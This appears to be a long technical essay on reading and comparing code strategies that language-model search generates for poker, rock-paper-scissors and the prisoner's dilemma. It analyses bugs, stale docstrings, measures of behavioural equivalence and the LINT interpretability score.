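The formula also explains how the bot treats the two simplest test opponents. Against AlwaysFold, p approaches 1, so a raise is worth nearly the whole pot whatever card the bot holds. Against AlwaysCall, p approaches 0, so the bot raises only if its equity is above one half. Hennes and colleagues explain this mechanism correctly in the full paper, although they write that the bot raises only "very strong hands" against AlwaysCall, when any hand with equity above one half is enough.

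An equilibrium player randomizes its bluffs. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on exploiting weak poker players, prints an equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker. With a Jack, the strategy bets 7.4% of the time when first to act and 29.6% of the time after the opponent has checked. The CSRO bot contains no randomness, so for a given card and set of counts it bluffs either every time or never.

A reader can work all this out from the code by hand in about an hour. If the strategy were a neural network, they would need many matches to discover that one fold changes its behaviour in only one of 16 situations.

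### A weakness that the test opponents could not expose

The bot's equity also depends on the opponent's actions in the current hand. If the opponent bets in the second round, the code doubles the weight of any card that would pair the shared card and multiplies the weight of every other card by 0.1. These numbers never change during a match and amount to an assumption that people rarely bet in the second round without a pair.

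Suppose the bot holds a King and the shared card is a Queen. Two Jacks, a Queen and a King remain. The bot beats either Jack, ties with the King and loses to the Queen, so its equity is 0.625 against an opponent who would bet with any card. But if the opponent called a raise in the first round and has now bet, the bot puts its equity at 0.067. Calling would cost 4 chips for a final pot of 14, which requires an equity of at least 0.286, so the bot folds.

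It does the same with every other hand that has no pair. Of the six combinations of private and shared card without a pair, a Queen with a shared King gives the bot's highest figure in this situation, 0.139. Raising as a bluff also looks unprofitable as long as the bot has no record of the opponent folding to a raise at this point.

An opponent can profit from this without looking at their own card. Say they check, call the bot's first-round raise and then bet as soon as the shared card appears. Four times out of five, the bot has no pair and folds, which earns the opponent 3 chips. In the remaining case the bot has a pair and raises, and an opponent who calls loses 11. The average is

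0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 11 = +0.2 chips per hand

The opponent would do better by folding to the bot's raise, which would reduce the loss to 7 and make the average +1.0, but this only works for a short time. After one such fold, the bot's estimate of p for that shared card rises to 0.50, and it starts raising with every hand in this situation. An opponent who keeps calling avoids this and can repeat the trick for the whole match.

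The three test opponents were unlikely to reveal the weakness because none of them tests what makes this bot fold. Reading the code is enough to design an opponent that exploits that weakness.

The bot is given the information it needs to avoid the problem, but its code never reads it. When a hand ends with both players showing their cards, the bot receives both cards, so it could count how often the opponent bets without a pair.

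### A docstring for a different program

The first docstring in the poker program describes a bot that reduces its whole strategy to a single "bravery" parameter. According to the docstring, this parameter rises and falls with the opponent's passivity and aggression. The docstring for the method that starts each new hand also mentions adapting "bravery".

The program contains no such parameter. The word appears only in those two docstrings, and no single number serves the same purpose under another name. The method that supposedly adapts it only records which seat the bot has. Instead, the bot has the separate counts for each situation and the expected-value formulas.

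If the program had one bravery parameter, as the docstring says, an opponent who folds a few times in the first round would face more bluffs in every round. In fact, those folds have no effect on the second round, so a reader who trusted the docstring would predict the wrong behavior. Other docstrings in the same file are accurate. The one on the method that chooses an action, for instance, correctly mentions expected value.

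The docstring also describes the strategy as hard for a learning opponent to model. But the bot's estimates of p depend only on the opponent's own past actions, so an opponent who knows the code can reproduce them exactly at any time by keeping the same counts.

Hennes and colleagues also mention bravery in the two-page conference version of their paper, where they write that inspection of the generated code shows "dynamic 'bravery' parameters" that adjust betting to the opponent's passivity. They may have had other programs in mind, since each run produced many and they published only one for poker. If they meant the published program, their description repeats its docstring and does not match its code. The full paper correctly describes the published program in terms of equity and the opponent's tendencies.

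### Lost cards and conflicting rules

The poker bot's error in counting cards is harder to see than a false docstring because the faulty line looks natural. The bot lists the cards the opponent might hold and gives each a starting weight of 1. It stores the weights in a Python dictionary, which can have only one entry per name. The snippet below shows what happens when the bot holds a Jack.

```python
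cards = ["J", "Q", "Q", "K", "K"]
weights = {card: 1.0 for card in cards}
# weights is now {"J": 1.0, "Q": 1.0, "K": 1.0}
```

The bot reduces the five cards its opponent could hold to three entries, one for each rank. It treats the ranks as equally likely, even though the opponent is twice as likely to hold a Queen as a Jack. A comment in the original code describes the weights as uniform, but they are uniform only across ranks, not across individual cards.

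The error makes the bot undervalue good hands and overvalue bad ones. Suppose the bot again holds a King with a shared Queen, but this time both players checked in the first round and the bot acts first. The hand's true equity is 0.625 if the opponent's check carries no information, but the bot calculates 0.50. With a Jack instead of the King, the true equity is 0.125 and the bot calculates 0.167.

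This fault sometimes changes the move. With the correct equity, bluffing with the Jack is justified only if p is above 0.632, but the bot's figure lowers the threshold to 0.615. If the opponent has folded to four of five earlier raises in this situation, the estimate of p is 5/8, or 0.625, and the bot bluffs when it should check. The effect is small here, which may be why a search that selects programs by score didn't eliminate the fault.

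In the first round, the error matters for the opening decision with a Jack. Losing the counts by itself raises the Jack's equity from 0.30 to 0.333. The bot bluffs once that figure passes 0.337, even if it has never seen a fold, so the remaining margin is only 0.004.

A different problem starts in the language model's prompt, which is inconsistent about the opening bets in Leduc poker. Its rules have the first player post a small blind of 1 chip and the second player a big blind of 2 (blinds are compulsory bets made before the cards are dealt). The first player then has to add a chip to stay in. But in the prompt's examples of what a program observes, both players have 99 of their 100 chips when the first player is about to act, and the pot holds 2, so each has paid the same ante.

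The examples conflict with the written rules in another place. Under those rules, a raise by the first player ends the raising in the first round, but one example shows the first player raising and the second player raising again.

The examples match the usual form of Leduc poker. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), which uses the game as a test, gives the standard rules as an ante of one chip each and at most two raises per round. So the programs almost certainly played with antes, regardless of the rules in the prompt.

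Most of the bot is unaffected because it calculates the amount needed to call from the chips it observes, but one condition depends on the blinds. When the bot sits second, it treats the opponent's opening call as a decision to pay to match a bet, then multiplies the weight of a Jack by 1.2 and that of a King by 0.5. With antes, that call is a free check. The comment beside the condition describes the second player as facing the big blind, which is wrong even under the prompt's rules because the second player posts it.

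The bot's ranking function correctly follows the standard rule that the higher private card wins when nobody has a pair, although the prompt describes this rule incorrectly. According to the prompt, the players split the pot if both have, for example, a King as their highest card. If the shared card is a King, a player with a Queen would therefore tie with a player with a Jack. The language model may have already known the standard rule, or programs that followed it may have scored better.

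### Lines that do nothing

The poker bot contains a good deal of dead code, meaning lines that never run or whose results are never used.

The largest piece of unnecessary code is in the method that estimates equity. About 40 lines go through the second round of betting and track who faces a bet. They set a variable for this in seven places, most of them with a comment, but the program never reads it. They also count the opponent's calls, and the program never uses that count. The rest of the program uses these lines only to determine whether the opponent has raised.

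A reader can't know this in advance. The comments make the section look important, but they contradict each other. According to one, the variable is true because the bot faces a bet, and according to another, because the opponent does. Someone trying to understand the strategy could spend a long time on this contradiction before finding that it doesn't affect any move.

Other leftovers are easier to dismiss. The program counts the hands it has played but never uses the count. It checks twice in a row whether the shared card is in the deck. It also has a branch for when no cards remain to serve as the shared card, with a comment that gives King against King as an example. Cards always remain, because dealing the two private cards leaves four of the six in the deck.

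Dead code does not make a strategy play worse, but it makes the program less readable. Although readers can inspect every line, they have to work out which lines have no effect.

### The rock-paper-scissors bot and its "theory of mind"

The rock-paper-scissors program, written by a language model, combines 32 simple predictors called experts. Each expert guesses the opponent's next move or abstains. One, for example, guesses that the opponent will repeat their last move. Eight others look up what the opponent did earlier in the match after a sequence matching the most recent one to eight moves. The program adds up the votes and plays the move that beats the guess with the highest total.

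The bot weights each expert's vote by its record. After each round, it multiplies every expert's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the expert guessed right. An expert that is always right settles at a score of about 67, and one that guesses at random settles at about 22. The weight of a vote is the score raised to the fifth power, so the expert that is always right, with three times the score, gets 3⁵ = 243 times the vote of a random one. It can outvote the other 31 experts even if they all guess at random and happen to agree on a different move. An expert that is right half the time gets only about 7.6 times the vote of a random one, so a group of random experts that agree on a different move can easily outvote it.

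An old success loses half its value in about 46 rounds, which lets the bot switch quickly between experts. But the tables behind many of the experts don't discount old moves, so in round 900 a move from round 10 counts as much as one from round 890. This matters to anyone planning to change their style of play halfway through a match.

The docstring is accurate on several points, including the sequences of up to eight moves, the fifth power and the random choice between tied predictions. Its claim that the committee includes every expert its competitors use, and more, cannot be checked from the file.

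The docstring reserves its highest praise for an expert with the name `meta_imitation`, which it presents as the bot's most critical. This expert is supposed to model how the opponent models the bot, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. It works in three steps:

1. It looks at five of the bot's other experts and finds the one with the highest score. It assumes that the opponent uses the same method to predict the bot.

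2. It applies that method to the bot's own past moves to get the move the opponent should expect.

3. It predicts that the opponent will play whatever beats that move.

One of the five methods, `reactive`, predicts a player's move from the other player's last move. When it has the highest score, step 2 fails because the method's table uses plain text such as "ROCK" as keys, but the code looks up a tuple (a fixed list in Python) containing only "ROCK". Python treats these as different keys, as this small example shows.

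```python
replies = {"ROCK": {"PAPER": 7, "SCISSORS": 2}}
replies.get("ROCK")     # finds the counts
replies.get(("ROCK",))  # finds nothing
```

The program doesn't crash or report an error. The expert just abstains, and keeps abstaining for as long as `reactive` leads the other four.

The bug probably has little effect because `meta_imitation` is largely redundant, which undermines the docstring more than the bug does. The committee already has five experts that each apply one of these methods to the bot's past moves and assume that the opponent will play the counter. Whichever method `meta_imitation` selects, it makes the same prediction as one of these five, unless random tie-breaking makes them differ. The comments label the five as level 1 of theory of mind and `meta_imitation` as level 2, but `meta_imitation` adds no extra level of reasoning. The supposedly critical expert usually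 just adds a second vote for a prediction that another expert has already made.

The assumption in step 1 is also doubtful. A method may predict the opponent well because the opponent's moves follow a simple pattern. That success is little evidence of how the opponent predicts the bot, if they try to at all.

Hennes and colleagues call this expert the program's most advanced component and describe it much as the docstring does. The code doesn't support singling it out, because it starts with the same score as every other expert and votes under the same rule. Deleting it and replaying the matches would show whether it contributes anything, but the paper reports no such test.

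### How a docstring can outlive its code

The paper does not include the earlier versions of either program, so readers can only infer where the "bravery" docstring came from. The poker prompt suggests a likely explanation.

That prompt gives the language model an existing program and instructions to make small edits. For each edit, the model copies up to four consecutive lines from the program and supplies their replacements. The edits are supposed to be short and leave out lines that do not change. Whether the new program survives then depends on its score.

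Comments and docstrings don't affect the score, so an edit that replaces the betting method but leaves the old docstring scores the same as one that updates both. The "bravery" docstring is also longer than four lines, so the model could not replace all of it in one edit. Most likely, an earlier version had a bravery parameter, and later edits replaced the code around the docstring piece by piece.

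Some details of the listing fit this account. The starting program in the appendix is a simple set of rules with no memory of the opponent, and its line ranking Jack, Queen and King appears unchanged in the final bot. Several comments read like notes on an edit rather than explanations of the code. In one, a method is described as now receiving an additional input, which is useful only to someone who knew the previous version.

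The language model might instead have described a bravery parameter in the docstring and then never implemented it. Only the edit history could show which explanation is right. In either case, nothing in the search favored correcting the docstring.

The same reasoning explains the dead code. Removing 40 useless lines doesn't raise the score and might break something, so a search guided only by score doesn't favor it. A fault like the lost card counts can also persist if it lowers the score too little to show up in noisy match results.

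The rock-paper-scissors prompt is for a complete program instead of small edits, and the resulting program's docstring matches its code much more closely. That would be expected if small edits cause the mismatch between docstring and code, but two programs are too few to establish that they do.

Stale text could also affect the search. In the poker runs, the language model read descriptions of its opponents instead of their code. If a description drew on a docstring like this one, the model would write its next program to counter a strategy the opponent doesn't use.

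### Repairing what a reader finds

Most of these faults take only a line or two to fix. Starting each rank with a weight equal to the number of cards left restores the lost cards. Using the move itself as the key fixes the `reactive` lookup. Deleting the unused variables and rewriting the docstring would not change any moves. The fixed assumption about late bets needs more work, but a programmer could replace it with counts from the hands the opponent has shown.

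A neural policy has no comparable place to make a correction. Someone might notice over many matches that a network folds too often to late bets. But no weight is labelled "chance of a bet without a pair", so the usual remedy would be further training, which could also change how the network plays in other situations.

Even in code, correcting a mistake can make a strategy weaker. For example, deleting the condition based on the non-existent blinds would stop the bot from treating a free check as a paid call. But a check does give information about the opponent's card. In the equilibrium strategy from *AlphaExploitem*, the first player checks 92.6% of the time with a Jack, 25.6% with a Queen and 24.6% with a King. After a check, the bot raises its estimate of the chance of a Jack and lowers that of a King, which is the right direction, though for the wrong reason and not strongly enough.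 Without the condition, it would not adjust for the check at all and might well lose more.

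## How can two code strategies be compared?

Anyone who repairs a strategy, or asks a language model to rewrite it, needs to know whether the new version still plays like the old one. Counting the different strategies among hundreds of programs produced by a search requires the same kind of comparison. Comparing the code alone is unreliable, because programs with similar code can play differently and the same strategy can be written in different ways.

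### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma can be written as very short programs. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match.

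```python
def tit_for_tat(opponent_moves):
    return "D" if "D" in opponent_moves[-1:] else "C"

def grim_trigger(opponent_moves):
    return "D" if "D" in opponent_moves else "C"

def copycat(opponent_moves):
    defect = False
    for move in opponent_moves:
        defect = (move == "D")
    return "D" if defect else "C"
```

The expression `[-1:]` selects the opponent's last move. Without those five characters, `tit_for_tat` would play grim trigger. The third program, `copycat`, looks quite different from the first but always makes the same move as the first does. Each pass through its loop overwrites the previous result, so only the opponent's last move affects its choice.

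Tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same move in every round against an opponent who always cooperates. Now suppose the opponent defects only in round 3 of 10, whatever the other player does.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat plays | C | C | C | D | C | |
| Tit-for-tat scores | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 each | 29 |
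| Grim trigger plays | C | C | C | D | D | |
| Grim trigger scores | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 each | 41 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger agree on 4 moves of 10 and score 29 and 41. Grim trigger does better only because this opponent never retaliates. The number of moves they agree on depends on when the opponent defects. They agree on 2 moves if it defects in round 1, and on all 10 if it defects in round 9, because the match then ends before tit-for-tat would start cooperating again.

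### What shared text predicts

Bashir and colleagues compared longer programs. They took 20 MicroRTS programs from a single search and paired each with the one that shared the most lines with it. These pairs had the same result (win, draw or loss) against ten fixed opponents 60.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for random pairs, so shared text did not help predict results. It helped slightly in predicting individual actions, where the closest texts agreed 79.9% of the time and random pairs 73.3%.

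They also print two programs with different texts that behaved identically by all their measures. The original puts the order to train workers in an inner loop, which gives it priority over every other order. The other program puts it in the outer loop, where other orders could use up the resources first. But at the start of the game the player has no barracks and can't afford one, so there is nothing else to buy. On a map with more starting resources, the two programs might well behave differently.

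Renaming can change nearly all of a program's text without changing any of its moves. For its SPARC benchmark, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) replaced every name in 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies with a meaningless string.

### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property, for example whether it plays exactly like tit-for-tat.

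No general test can determine whether two code strategies are equivalent. For any computer program P, one can write a strategy that runs P for n steps in round n, defects if P has finished by then, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. This strategy is equivalent to tit-for-tat exactly when P never finishes. A general test for equivalence could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

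The construction works only if matches can have unlimited length. If a match has ten rounds, running P for ten steps answers the question. More generally, a computer can compare two deterministic strategies for a finite game by trying every history. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, only the opponent's first nine moves can affect a reply, so there are just 2⁹ = 512 sequences to check.

Bounded memory makes an exact comparison possible even when a match can go on forever. Tit-for-tat only has to remember whether the last move was a defection, and grim trigger whether there has ever been one. Between them, they can distinguish three situations:

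- The opponent has never defected. Both cooperate.
- The opponent defected in the last round. Both defect.
- The opponent defected earlier but cooperated in the last round. Tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects.

This covers every possible history. It also explains why playing against an opponent who always defects distinguishes the two strategies no better than playing against one who always cooperates.

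Larger programs can rarely be compared by checking every case. In 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's moves before the final round can form 3⁹⁹⁹ different sequences, a 477-digit number. Checking every memory state instead doesn't help much, since one kilobyte of working memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Special methods can still prove particular pairs of programs equivalent.

### Asking a language model

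Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a reader from correctly judging whether two strategies behave the same way for most pairs that come up in practice. Several groups have tested language models on this task, though with general-purpose code rather than game strategies.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs. The best model, o3-mini, judged 78.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models tended to judge programs non-equivalent when their structure differed a lot. On code for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones.

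Later results depend heavily on where the pairs come from. For *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made pairs by applying one to five small automatic edits, such as renaming a variable or swapping plus and minus, to short Python programs. The best of five models judged 99.69% of these pairs correctly and the worst 55.49%. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% correctly, but it identified the responsible edit in only 54.44% of the pairs that differed in behaviour.

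*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) used programs that different people had written for the same contest problem, which is closer to comparing two independently written strategies. The model o4-mini, which scored 97% on artificially edited pairs, correctly classified 80% of the equivalent Python pairs and 93% of the non-equivalent ones. As the problems got harder, the share of non-equivalent pairs that it misclassified as equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. It also made this mistake more often when the two programs had a similar structure. When it was given each of 900 pairs three times, its answers were inconsistent for 18% of them.

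Newer models share some of these weaknesses. Of 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both missed 24. Sun and colleagues picked these pairs because o4-mini had failed on them, so the newer models' overall accuracy is probably much higher.

A model's verdict that two programs differ is easy to check if it comes with an input on which they disagree, because anyone can run both. No single input can confirm a verdict that they are equivalent. The answer keys have the same limitation. Saghatchian and colleagues note that a failed test proves that two programs differ, whereas their "equivalent" pairs have only passed the same tests.

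### Measuring agreement

The usual alternative to reading both programs is to run them against the same opponents and measure how closely they agree. Bashir and colleagues defined three such measures for their LINT score, which estimates how interpretable a program is. Below, π and π′ are the two policies.

The *action measure* is the share of visited states in which both choose the same action:

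Action(π, π′) = (number of states s in S(π) with π(s) = π′(s)) / (number of states in S(π))

S(π) contains the states in which π has to act during its own matches. For each state, the experimenter checks whether π′ would choose the same action. Routine moves can outweigh important ones in this comparison. Most actions in MicroRTS involve workers gathering resources, so two policies with quite different battle plans can agree most of the time. Even programs found by searching on a different map chose the same action as the originals in 56.4% of states.

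The result can also depend on which strategy's matches supply the states. For example, suppose tit-for-tat and a strategy that defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on each play 10 rounds against grim trigger. In tit-for-tat's match, both players always cooperate, so the two strategies differ only in round 1 and agree on 9 of 10 moves. In the other strategy's match, grim trigger defects from round 2 on and tit-for-tat would defect from round 3 on, so the two strategies agree only on the move in round 2.

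The *outcome measure* compares win-draw-loss records against a fixed set of opponents:

Outcome(π, π′) = (number of opponents against whom π and π′ get the same result) / (number of opponents)

If every policy beats the opponents, or none does, all policies look the same. Bashir and colleagues therefore left out opponents that won or lost every match against the programs they were studying. The measure is still coarse, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

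The *feature measure* is a distance, so 0 means no difference. It counts selected features of each match and adds up the differences:

Feature(π, π′) = the average over opponents of |F₁(π) − F₁(π′)| + … + |F₇(π) − F₇(π′)|, scaled to run from 0 to 1

For MicroRTS, the seven features are the numbers of units or buildings of six types and the amount of resources collected. Programs that were close by this measure had the same result against 77.0% of the opponents, compared with 60.0% for programs with similar text. But the counts leave out what the units do and when. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who alternate between cooperating and defecting, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection, cooperate equally often over ten rounds but never make the same move in the same round.

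The table applies these ideas to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, using the number of times each cooperates as the only feature. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for tit-for-tat.

| Opponent over 10 rounds | Moves on which they agree | Results | Times each cooperates | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | draw, draw | 10, 10 | 30, 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | loss, loss | 1, 1 | 9, 9 |
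| Defects only in round 3 | 4 | draw, win | 9, 3 | 29, 41 |

With only the first two opponents, all three measures show perfect agreement. Adding more opponents who never change their behaviour wouldn't help.

### Scores against a population

Win-draw-loss records work best in zero-sum games. They can mislead in the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, yet had the highest average score in both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980.

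A payoff vector keeps the scores themselves. It lists what a policy earns against each opponent o₁ to oₙ in a population:

v(π) = (u(π, o₁), u(π, o₂), …, u(π, oₙ))

Against the three opponents in the table, tit-for-tat has the score vector (30, 9, 29) and grim trigger has (30, 9, 41). The distance between two such vectors measures how differently the policies score.

A strategy's scores against a few well-chosen opponents can largely predict its overall performance. Axelrod found that the scores against five of the 63 strategies in his second tournament accounted for about 98% of the variation in average score. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recreated the tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and got about 96% with the same five.

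However, predicting a strategy's average score is easier than identifying how it plays. The two alternating players, one starting with C and the other with D, make opposite moves in every round. Both still score 40 against a constant cooperator and 5 against a constant defector, so their vectors match. Tit-for-tat separates them because it reacts to the order of their moves. Against it, the player that starts with C scores 28 and the other scores 25.

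### Fingerprints

Evolutionary search can create strategies for simple games faster than people can analyse them. *Fingerprints* (Ashlock, Kim and VonRoeschlaub, 2004) addresses this problem by testing each strategy against a continuous range of opponents instead of a short list.

Fingerprinting starts with a probe, which is an ordinary strategy such as tit-for-tat, and modifies it. In each round, the modified probe cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y and otherwise moves as the original would. A strategy's fingerprint is its expected score against the modified probe, as a function of x and y. Since the calculation uses only moves and scores, it can be used to compare a program with a neural network.

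If x + y = 1, the original probe has no influence, and the opponent simply cooperates with probability x. In a long match, grim trigger sooner or later meets a defection and then always defects. It earns 5 with probability x and 1 otherwise. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move, so it too cooperates with probability x. Their average scores per round are:

grim trigger = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, if x is below 1

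tit-for-tat = x(3x) + (1 − x)(5x + 1 − x) = 1 + 3x − x²

| Chance that the opponent cooperates (x) | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 2.99 | 4.96 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The gap between the strategies is widest against opponents who almost always cooperate, but the strategies are indistinguishable against one who always cooperates.

The Axelrod Python library, an open-source collection of over 230 strategies for the game, estimates fingerprints by simulation. The user chooses a strategy, a probe and the spacing of a grid of values for x and y. One example in the documentation uses steps of 0.01 and plays two matches of 50 rounds at each point. The library also offers a "transitive fingerprint", which records how often a strategy cooperates in each round against a range of opponents. This would show grim trigger's cooperation rate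 falling toward zero over the match while tit-for-tat's stays level.

Different strategies can still have the same fingerprint. *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014) gives the example of Pavlov and Fortress-2, which play exact reverses of each other but have the same expected score. Its method distinguishes them by recording more than the score. Fortress-3, which cooperates only after the opponent has played a "password" of two defections, is a harder case. Even with this method, its fingerprint is close to that of a player who always defects.

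### Reviving Axelrod's programs

A common reason to compare two code strategies is to check whether one is a correct copy of the other. *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), which introduced the Axelrod library, states that researchers often describe strategies too vaguely for anyone to recreate them without the source code. The Fortran code for all 63 strategies in Axelrod's second tournament survives. Knight and colleagues changed it only as much as modern compilers required and called the original functions from Python, which avoided the risk of errors in rewriting them.

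They ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and had the highest average score. Forty of the 63 strategies changed rank from the original results, mostly by one to three places. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. A strategy named Champion after its author fell from second to twelfth, yet it scored only 0.07 fewer points per move than the new runner-up.

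The leading strategies cooperated almost perfectly with one another, so their matches showed little about how they differed. Knight and colleagues then added noise by giving each move a 1% chance of flipping. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed substantially, because the strategies now had to respond to defections that would otherwise not have occurred.

Champion also turned out to have a bug. It counts how often the opponent has cooperated, but the original code never sets the count to zero at the start of a match. The count still starts at zero in the first match, but later matches may start with the previous match's count, depending on the compiler. A leftover count makes the new opponent look more cooperative than it is, so Champion retaliates less readily.

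Knight and colleagues fixed the bug by adding one line and used the corrected version in their analysis. They also wrote a new Python version of Champion from Axelrod's published description, but it still moved further from its original rank than any other top strategy. It is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 results, since Axelrod may have run each match separately.

A comparison can reveal only the differences that arise in the situations it tests. The faulty and corrected versions of Champion can make the same moves throughout a first match, against any opponent and for any number of rounds. The difference can show up only when the same running program plays a second match.

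## How can the interpretability of a code strategy be measured?

Papers on code policies usually print a program or two and call them interpretable. Hennes and colleagues aim to do more, asking as one of their three research questions whether CSRO's programs are "demonstrably more interpretable" than the neural policies that ordinary PSRO produces. They answer the other two questions, about exploitability and strength of play, with tables of scores. For this one, they describe in prose how the two best programs work. They report no measure of interpretability, no study with readers and no attempt to interpret one of the neural networks, so the question remains open.

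A description like this is weak evidence because it can be wrong, as with the paper's praise for the largely redundant `meta_imitation`. Even an accurate description may not explain why a program works. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines programs that language models evolved for packing items into as few bins as possible. For two of these programs, the researchers conclude that someone reading the code could not have predicted that it would beat Best Fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. They came to understand one of the two by watching how it behaved in experiments, not by reading its formula.

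### The LINT score

Bashir and colleagues replace the human reader with language models. If a program is interpretable, a reader should be able to explain it in ordinary language, and the explanation should contain enough to write a program that plays the same way. The LINT score tests this in four steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, receives the program and, if the language is unfamiliar, a description of it. It writes an explanation for someone who wants to learn about the program.

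2. Another model, the verifier, checks the explanation for programming jargon and keywords. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new explanation.

3. A third model, the reconstructor, receives the explanation but not the program, and writes a program that fits it.

4. The researchers run both programs and compare their behaviour, for example with the action, outcome or feature measure from the previous section.

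For a set of n programs, the score is the average

LINT = (1/n) × the sum, over all programs π in the set, of B(π, π′)

Here π′ is the reconstruction of π, and B is the chosen measure of behaviour. A perfect score is 1, or 0 for the feature measure.

Without restrictions on the explanation, the explainer could dictate the program. For example, it could list all 57,500 weights of a neural network, and the reconstruction would be perfect without anyone having understood the network. Bashir and colleagues therefore require a high-level explanation that avoids jargon and doesn't go through the code line by line, though it may include numbers. They added the verifier because GPT-4, the model they used, sometimes broke these rules with phrases such as "after a nested for-loop". But the verifier checks only for jargon and keywords, so a line-by-line account in plain English could still pass.

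Language models give different answers each time, so each explanation gets five reconstructions, and only the best one counts. This scoring is generous because if a single reconstruction has a 30% chance of matching the original, the chance that at least one of five matches is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The six-line rock-paper-scissors program from the first section shows what the score depends on. A natural explanation of the program would be "play the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far". Suppose the reconstructor writes a program that opens with rock and breaks ties in favour of the move the opponent made first. Against an opponent who repeats scissors, paper, rock, the original loses all 1,000 rounds, while the reconstruction plays rock every time and finishes one point ahead. The two programs choose the same move in only one round in three because the explanation left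 out the tie-break.

### Results with GPT-4

Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 in all their experiments, so their results describe a language model from 2023. They first tested ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as finding prime numbers or playing tic-tac-toe. They compared these with ten programs for the same tasks that had won the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition to write baffling code. Each program's score was the share of inputs for which its reconstruction gave the correct output. Every ordinary program scored 1.0 and every obfuscated one scored 0.0. When GPT-4 explained an obfuscated program that lists subsets, it referred to items marked "greater than normal" without saying what that meant.

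Few real programs are as clear as a textbook exercise or as obscure as a contest winner, so the MicroRTS experiment used smaller differences in clarity. It included 20 policies that Local Learner had found and 10 that people had written in Java. The researchers padded each program with lines meant to have no effect on play, such as an order for a worker to train soldiers, which only a barracks can do. At level 1, they added 10 lines to the computer-written programs and 38 to the human-written ones. At level 2, they added 23 and 71.

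| Programs | Measure | As written | Level 1 | Level 2 | Random program from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written | Action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| | Outcome | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| | Feature (0 is best) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.418 |
| Human-written | Action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | – |
| | Outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 | – |
| | Feature (0 is best) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 | – |

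All the measures get worse as the padding grows, as Bashir and colleagues predicted, and the last column shows by how much. At level 2, a reconstruction of a computer-written program agrees with the original no more often than a different program picked at random from the same 20, and it matches the original's wins and losses less often. This is despite the reconstruction being the best of five attempts, while the random program is a single draw. GPT-4's explanation of such a program was therefore no more useful than a random pick, even though the padding was supposed to leave the program's play unchanged.

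A readability score should drop when clutter is added to the code, but the size of the drop depends on how easily the clutter confuses GPT-4. A patient reader who knows that workers can't train soldiers could cross out many of the added lines in a few minutes.

One of the level 2 lines may change how the strategy plays. It orders the training of up to nine heavy units, inside a loop that runs through all the player's units. If one of those units is a barracks without an order, it will start training. Some of the drop at level 2 could reflect this change in play. However, action agreement also fell at level 1, from 0.945 to 0.866, and level 1 has no such line.

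The human-written programs' scores fell less, despite receiving about three times as many extra lines. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's knowledge of Java, which made it hard to mislead, whereas its only information about the Microlanguage came from the prompt. The Java programs also came from a public collection on GitHub and may have been in GPT-4's training data, so their higher scores are poor evidence that people write more interpretable strategies than a search does.

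### Good scores for wrong explanations

The previous section described two MicroRTS programs that played identically despite their different texts. One was an original and the other was its LINT reconstruction. GPT-4's explanation of the original is partly wrong. It describes the barracks as "a forward base closer to the enemy territory", but the command places the barracks in the cell beside the worker, on the side facing the enemy. It also describes harvesting resources "up to 25 units", which sounds like a limit on the amount collected, but 25 is the maximum number of workers sent to collect.

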